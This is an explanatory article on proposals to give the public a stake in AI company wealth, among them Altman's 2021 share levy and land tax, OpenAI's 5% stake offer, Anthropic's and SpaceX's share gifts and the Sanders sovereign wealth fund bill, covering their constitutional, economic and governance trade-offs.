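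### The constitutional problem

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states according to population. The Sixteenth Amendment removed this requirement for income taxes in 1913, but not for taxes on property. Since the 1790s, judges have treated a land tax as one of the clearest examples of a direct tax.

For example, two states might each have 10 million people, with land worth $2 trillion in the first and $500 billion in the second. A 2.5% tax on both would raise $62.5 billion. Because their populations are equal, each state's landowners would have to pay half, or $31.25 billion. The rate would be about 1.6% in the first state and 6.25% in the second. The owner of a $200,000 plot would owe $3,125 in the richer state and $12,500 in the poorer one.

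Altman already wanted a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rates, and the same amendment could exempt the land tax from this rule. The amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each house of Congress and the approval of 38 states. States can tax land without an amendment, but then each would decide whether to join.

The share levy has a stronger legal basis if courts treat it as an excise, a tax on an activity such as doing business as a corporation. An excise has to be uniform across the country, but Congress doesn't have to divide it among the states by population. Law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that Congress could impose an excise on AI companies and collect it in new shares, an approach that Senator Bernie Sanders adopted in a 2026 bill. They cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster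 shells.

The oyster case supports payment in something other than cash, but it does not settle whether the levy is an excise, because the population rule binds Congress and not the states. A more useful precedent is *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), in which the Court upheld a federal tax on corporations, measured by their income, as an excise on doing business in corporate form. Opponents would reply that a tax measured by a company's whole market value is really a tax on property. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on shareholders' portions of undistributed foreign profits and expressly left open whether Congress can tax wealth. The levy's legality is therefore uncertain, but it looks more likely to be upheld than a federal land tax that is not divided among the states by population.

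### Who would have the power to pass it

In a June 2021 interview, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, the journalist Ezra Klein asked Altman how anyone would manage to tax the owners of capital and land much more heavily if AI made them much more powerful.

Altman answered that giving people shares would transfer some power to them over time. Klein pointed out that the law would never pass unless power shifted first. Altman suggested writing the rules before the wealth arrives, as OpenAI had done by limiting how much its investors could earn. OpenAI dropped that limit when it restructured in 2025, so the example now supports Klein's objection.

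Later in the interview, Klein said Altman took policy more seriously than power. "Policy reflects power," Klein told him. "It doesn't precede it." Altman conceded, "if there is a big bug in my thinking, this is likely it."

California's vote in November 2026 is also evidence for Klein's view. Proposition 40 lost by 52.8% to 47.2% after billionaires spent $378 million against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). That ban does not apply to Congress.

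Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed Proposition 40, so money was not the only obstacle. Wealthy people sometimes lose these contests. In the same election, voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for people with high incomes. Altman's plan might win more support than Proposition 40 because it would promise every adult citizen a payment, whereas most of the money from Proposition 40 would have gone to healthcare. But the land tax would also give tens of millions of homeowners a new yearly bill.

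## From a yearly tax to one-time stakes in AI companies, 2024 to 2026

### A test of $1,000 a month

The $13,500 a year that Altman promised comes to $1,125 a month. In July 2024 OpenResearch, a non-profit he helped found and fund, published results from an experiment with payments of nearly that amount. For three years from late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month to spend however they liked. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. Participants were aged 21 to 40, and their household incomes averaged about $30,000 before the study.

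Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working or looking for work. Excluding the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, or roughly 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. They used the time mainly for leisure and did not end up in better jobs. Their spending rose by about $310 a month, with the largest increases for food, rent and transport.

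Jones and Marinescu found almost no change in employment in Alaska. Their finding is compatible with the experiment's result, because a thousand recipients spread over two states can't raise local spending the way a statewide dividend does. The experiment is also weak evidence about the effects of a permanent payment, which is worth far more over a lifetime and might lead people to reduce their hours further. In the economy Altman expects, where machines do much of the work, the lost hours would matter less than they do today.

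In May 2024, shortly before the results came out, Altman suggested on the *All-In* podcast that people might receive computing power instead of money, an idea he called "universal basic compute". Everyone would get a slice of the capacity that runs a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it to a cause such as cancer research. He didn't work out how big the slice would be or who would pay for it.

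A slice of computing power is a risky substitute for cash. If the price of computing halves, a slice that sold for $100 a month will sell for $50, even though it can still do the same work. Someone who sells their slice to pay rent would then get half as much money, while someone who uses it to run AI would be unaffected.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

OpenAI returned to the idea of shared ownership in April 2026 with a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The paper called for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The fund could invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and pay its returns directly to citizens.

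OpenAI's paper proposed that government and the industry jointly decide where the fund's first money would come from, according to the passage Gardels quotes in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. Gardels named as the source the levy Altman had proposed earlier, 2.5% a year in shares, which OpenAI had not included.

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* also leaves out the land tax. It instead suggests higher taxes on capital gains at the top, on corporate income or on lasting returns from AI, and perhaps taxes related to automated labour. These would mainly replace payroll taxes, which help pay for programmes such as Social Security and would raise less if wages fell. Taxing corporate income would bring back the problem of hidden profits that Altman had wanted to avoid in 2021.

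OpenAI therefore kept the idea of universal ownership but dropped the rules needed to calculate a payment. It also replaced Altman's pass-through fund with something closer to an endowment, which would pay out much less at first.

OpenAI described the ideas as early and exploratory, and had received more than 400 responses by June. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected reactions from policy specialists. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, thought the ideas were sound but old, and saw a gap between naming solutions and building ways to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism" and wanted the industry to put its lobbying money behind the agenda instead. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, took the paper more seriously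 as a way to set an agenda, but warned that OpenAI had more at stake in the outcome than anyone else.

### The 5% plan

A more definite proposal emerged in the summer of 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the US government a stake in the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the stake at 1% to 5% and describes more than a year of talks with White House officials. Altman wanted the other leading AI developers to give similar stakes.

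The plan was modeled on Alaska's fund, with donated shares in place of oil money. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% of the company was worth $42.6 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*. Divided among 250 million adults, that would be a one-time payment of about $170 each. If a fund instead kept the shares and paid out 5% of their value annually, each adult would get $8.52 a year.

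Stakes in other developers would raise the payment. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose rival bill would take half of the largest AI companies, estimates that this half is worth $7 trillion. By that estimate, the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total, and a 5% stake in them would be worth $700 billion. Paying out 5% of that stake each year would give each adult $140 a year, about a hundredth of what Altman promised in 2021.

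Accounts of the payout differ. The Fulcrum describes an "Altman plan" in which the Treasury would receive company stakes worth $800 billion and sell them over ten years. Without investment gains, each adult would receive $320 a year, and payments would stop after the tenth year.

The talks had produced no agreement by July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reported that they were at a very early stage and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Universal Asset Owners found no sign that Anthropic, Google or Meta, the other companies named in press reports, had agreed to take part.

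### Shares from Anthropic and SpaceX

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, announced its own Public Benefit Fund, to which it would commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approved. Eight days later, Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). The filing did not mention a stockholder vote. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each in November. At that price, the fund's holding is worth about $70 billion, well above the stake OpenAI had discussed.

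But no citizen has a claim on that money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic's board decides who gets what until it approves a governance structure. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to non-profits and direct payments to "specific populations" as possible uses, and rules out lobbying and political giving. The shares cost other shareholders almost nothing until the fund gives them away or sells them, because until then Anthropic in effect owns a piece of itself.

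Each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, Anthropic's board may contribute up to another 2% to the fund. From a starting price of $83, the first three milestones are $124.50, $186.75 and about $280, so the fund could reach roughly 11%. The price must close above a milestone on at least 90 of 120 trading days, so a brief jump doesn't trigger a contribution.

How Anthropic's rule compares with Altman's 2021 levy depends on how fast the company grows. At the 7.2% annual growth Altman assumed, a company takes almost six years to grow by 50%. Over that time, his levy would give the public about 13% of the company, while Anthropic's rule would add at most 2%. If the company grew by 50% in a single year, the two amounts would be nearly equal, though Anthropic's board could decide to add nothing.

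SpaceX, the rocket company that also owns the AI developer xAI, is giving shares to children. The gift began as a personal pledge by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, to give a share to every child in America. Goswami (2026), in *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children*, wrote that the gift could be worth $10.8 billion, about 1% of Musk's SpaceX holdings.

SpaceX (2026) joined in on 25 November, committing one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, a type of tax-advantaged investment account for children. It also announced that Musk would match the number of shares it gives. There were almost 70 million of these accounts in early October, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Musk's 2027 SpaceX Share Gift Will Use Trump Accounts* (2026). If 70 million children shared $10.8 billion equally, each would get about $154.

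Many children could miss out, depending on what counts as "active," which SpaceX's announcement does not define. *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reported that the government opened about 60 million of the accounts automatically and that families claimed fewer than 1% of those in the first week.

SpaceX's own gift, like Altman's levy, consists of newly issued shares. It is also closer to his plan than Anthropic's fund is, because it gives shares directly to individuals. But the gift is voluntary and happens only once.

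### The Sanders bill

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would make the transfer compulsory and much larger. According to its summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, each of the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of its equity into a national fund.

The tax would apply to companies that take in at least $200 million a year from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Existing companies would owe it 90 days after the bill became law, and others within 90 days of reaching the threshold. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million to give the public a half stake, because issuing 50 million would give the public only a third.

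AI companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI operations within 90 days, so that the fund would own half of only the AI business. This would be hard at a company like Google, which uses the same data centres and many of the same engineers for AI, search and advertising. Officials would also have to decide which business gets the shared assets, and owners would have a reason to put as much as possible in the untaxed one.

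A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They would vote the fund's shares to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders also wants the government to have equal representation on company boards, according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), which supports his aims but prefers a different plan.

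Owning half of a company does not guarantee half the votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. Half of the ordinary voting shares would therefore carry just under 25% of that vote. The general vote elects only three of seven directors, and a separate trust elects the other four. The Sanders bill tries to address such arrangements by requiring companies to hand over equity in exact proportion to their existing equity, presumably including special shares. This requirement would be harder to apply to a trust's right to appoint directors.

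The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people, including children. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, uses the same figure. Paying that much would require the government to spend the whole amount on direct payments, but the bill also lets it use the money for health care, education and housing.

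If the AI companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its shares every year to raise cash for its payments, and its 50% stake in each company would fall to 25% after about 14 years. Rising share prices could keep the payments up, but the commission would lose votes as the fund sold shares. The public could receive the payments and keep its control only if the companies paid out a lot of cash.

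Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Comparing the three plans

| | Altman's 2021 plan | 5% plan | Sanders bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Large companies and landowners | Leading AI developers | AI companies with at least $200 million in yearly AI receipts |
| Rate | 2.5% of market value | Up to 5% of equity | 50% of equity |
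| Frequency | Every year | Once | Once per company |
| Compulsory | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who votes the shares | Unspecified | Undecided | Public commission |
| Yearly payment | About $13,500 per adult after ten years | $8.52 per adult from OpenAI alone, or about $140 from all large AI companies | About $1,000 per person |

The rates in the table are hard to compare because one tax is due every year and the others only once. The pricing formula used earlier makes them comparable, with the same 4-point gap between required return and growth. Altman's levy costs today's shareholders 38% of their company's value. A one-time gift of 5% costs them as much as a permanent levy of 0.21% a year, and a one-time tax of 50% costs them as much as a permanent levy of 4% a year.

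By this measure, the 5% plan would take from AI companies about a twelfth of what Altman wanted in 2021, and nothing from other companies or landowners. The Sanders bill is harsher than his levy, but by much less than the twentyfold difference between 50% and 2.5%.

### The government as shareholder and regulator

Supporters of public stakes want the public to own part of AI before most of the gains arrive, and OpenAI describes its offer the same way. Giving shares also means a company doesn't need to find cash. Supporters can point to Intel, a chipmaker in which the US government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025. Axios reported that Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% since then, helped by a rally across the chip industry. But one lucky investment doesn't show whether the government should own part of companies it regulates.

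While the government and OpenAI discussed a stake, the government was still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. If the government owned shares, it would lose money by delaying a release. Suppose a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 10%, or about $85 billion. A 5% stake would lose $4.3 billion, which would reduce each adult's yearly payment by less than a dollar, and few voters would notice. But a 10% fall in a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and reduce everyone's payment by about $100 a year, so politicians would face real pressure to allow the release.

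Sanders answers that public owners could use their votes to make companies safer. His commissioners would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition and environmental sustainability, but also the fund's solvency. Those goals conflict when a dangerous product is profitable. His office also argues that if AI companies lose value, the companies would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund's value would still fall, and so would the payments.

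The bigger worry with a small voluntary stake is favouritism. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win over the administration. A government that owned part of OpenAI alone would also have a reason to favour it over competitors. Equal stakes in every leading developer would weaken that incentive, though smaller companies outside the arrangement would still be at a disadvantage. Other critics object to the size of the offer. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that the fund is either based on hype or far too small to make up for the damage AI does.

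A tax would raise money without making the government a shareholder, and Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, urged Congress to "JUST. TAX. THEM." A government that relies on AI companies for tax revenue still has some interest in their profits. If it owned shares, it would also have votes and a share price that officials could watch every day.

A fund can have some protection from politicians. The Hoover Institution points to Canada's public pension investor, which manages over C$700 billion. An independent process selects its directors, the law separates its assets from the government's budget, and changing that law requires broad agreement among the provinces and the federal government. Sanders's commission would have weaker protection, since the president and the Senate would choose its members and a later Congress could rewrite its rules by ordinary law. A fund without voting rights,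 or one required to invest across the whole market, would have less reason to interfere with any one company, but it would give up the influence over AI that Sanders wants.

### How a 50% levy would affect new companies

A one-time tax that nobody expected can't discourage investments people have already made. But the Sanders tax would apply once to each company, so anyone starting an AI company after the law passed would know that if the company succeeded, they would have to hand over half of it.

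Suppose a startup has a 10% chance of being worth $2 billion and will otherwise fail. Investors who care only about the average outcome would value it at $200 million. If the government were to take half when it succeeds, they would value it at $100 million, and some startups would no longer find funding. The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would also discourage investment, but it would treat AI companies like other large companies, so investors would have less reason to move their money out of AI.

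Because the tax applies only above a threshold, a company worth $10 billion with $199 million in yearly AI receipts would owe nothing, but another $1 million in sales would cost its owners $5 billion. To avoid the tax, its managers might turn away customers, split the company in two or sell it to a foreign buyer. To limit some of this avoidance, the bill would require customers who buy more than $25 million of AI services to report the purchase to the tax authorities. Companies that move abroad would still owe the tax if their managers stayed in the United States or most of their shareholders remained the same.

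Congress could remove the jump by taking a percentage that rises with a company's size, starting near zero at $200 million in receipts. This would raise less from companies just above the threshold, but most of the $7 trillion would come from a few very large companies. The change would not restore the incentive to build another company that large, because the founders of a very successful company would still lose half of it.
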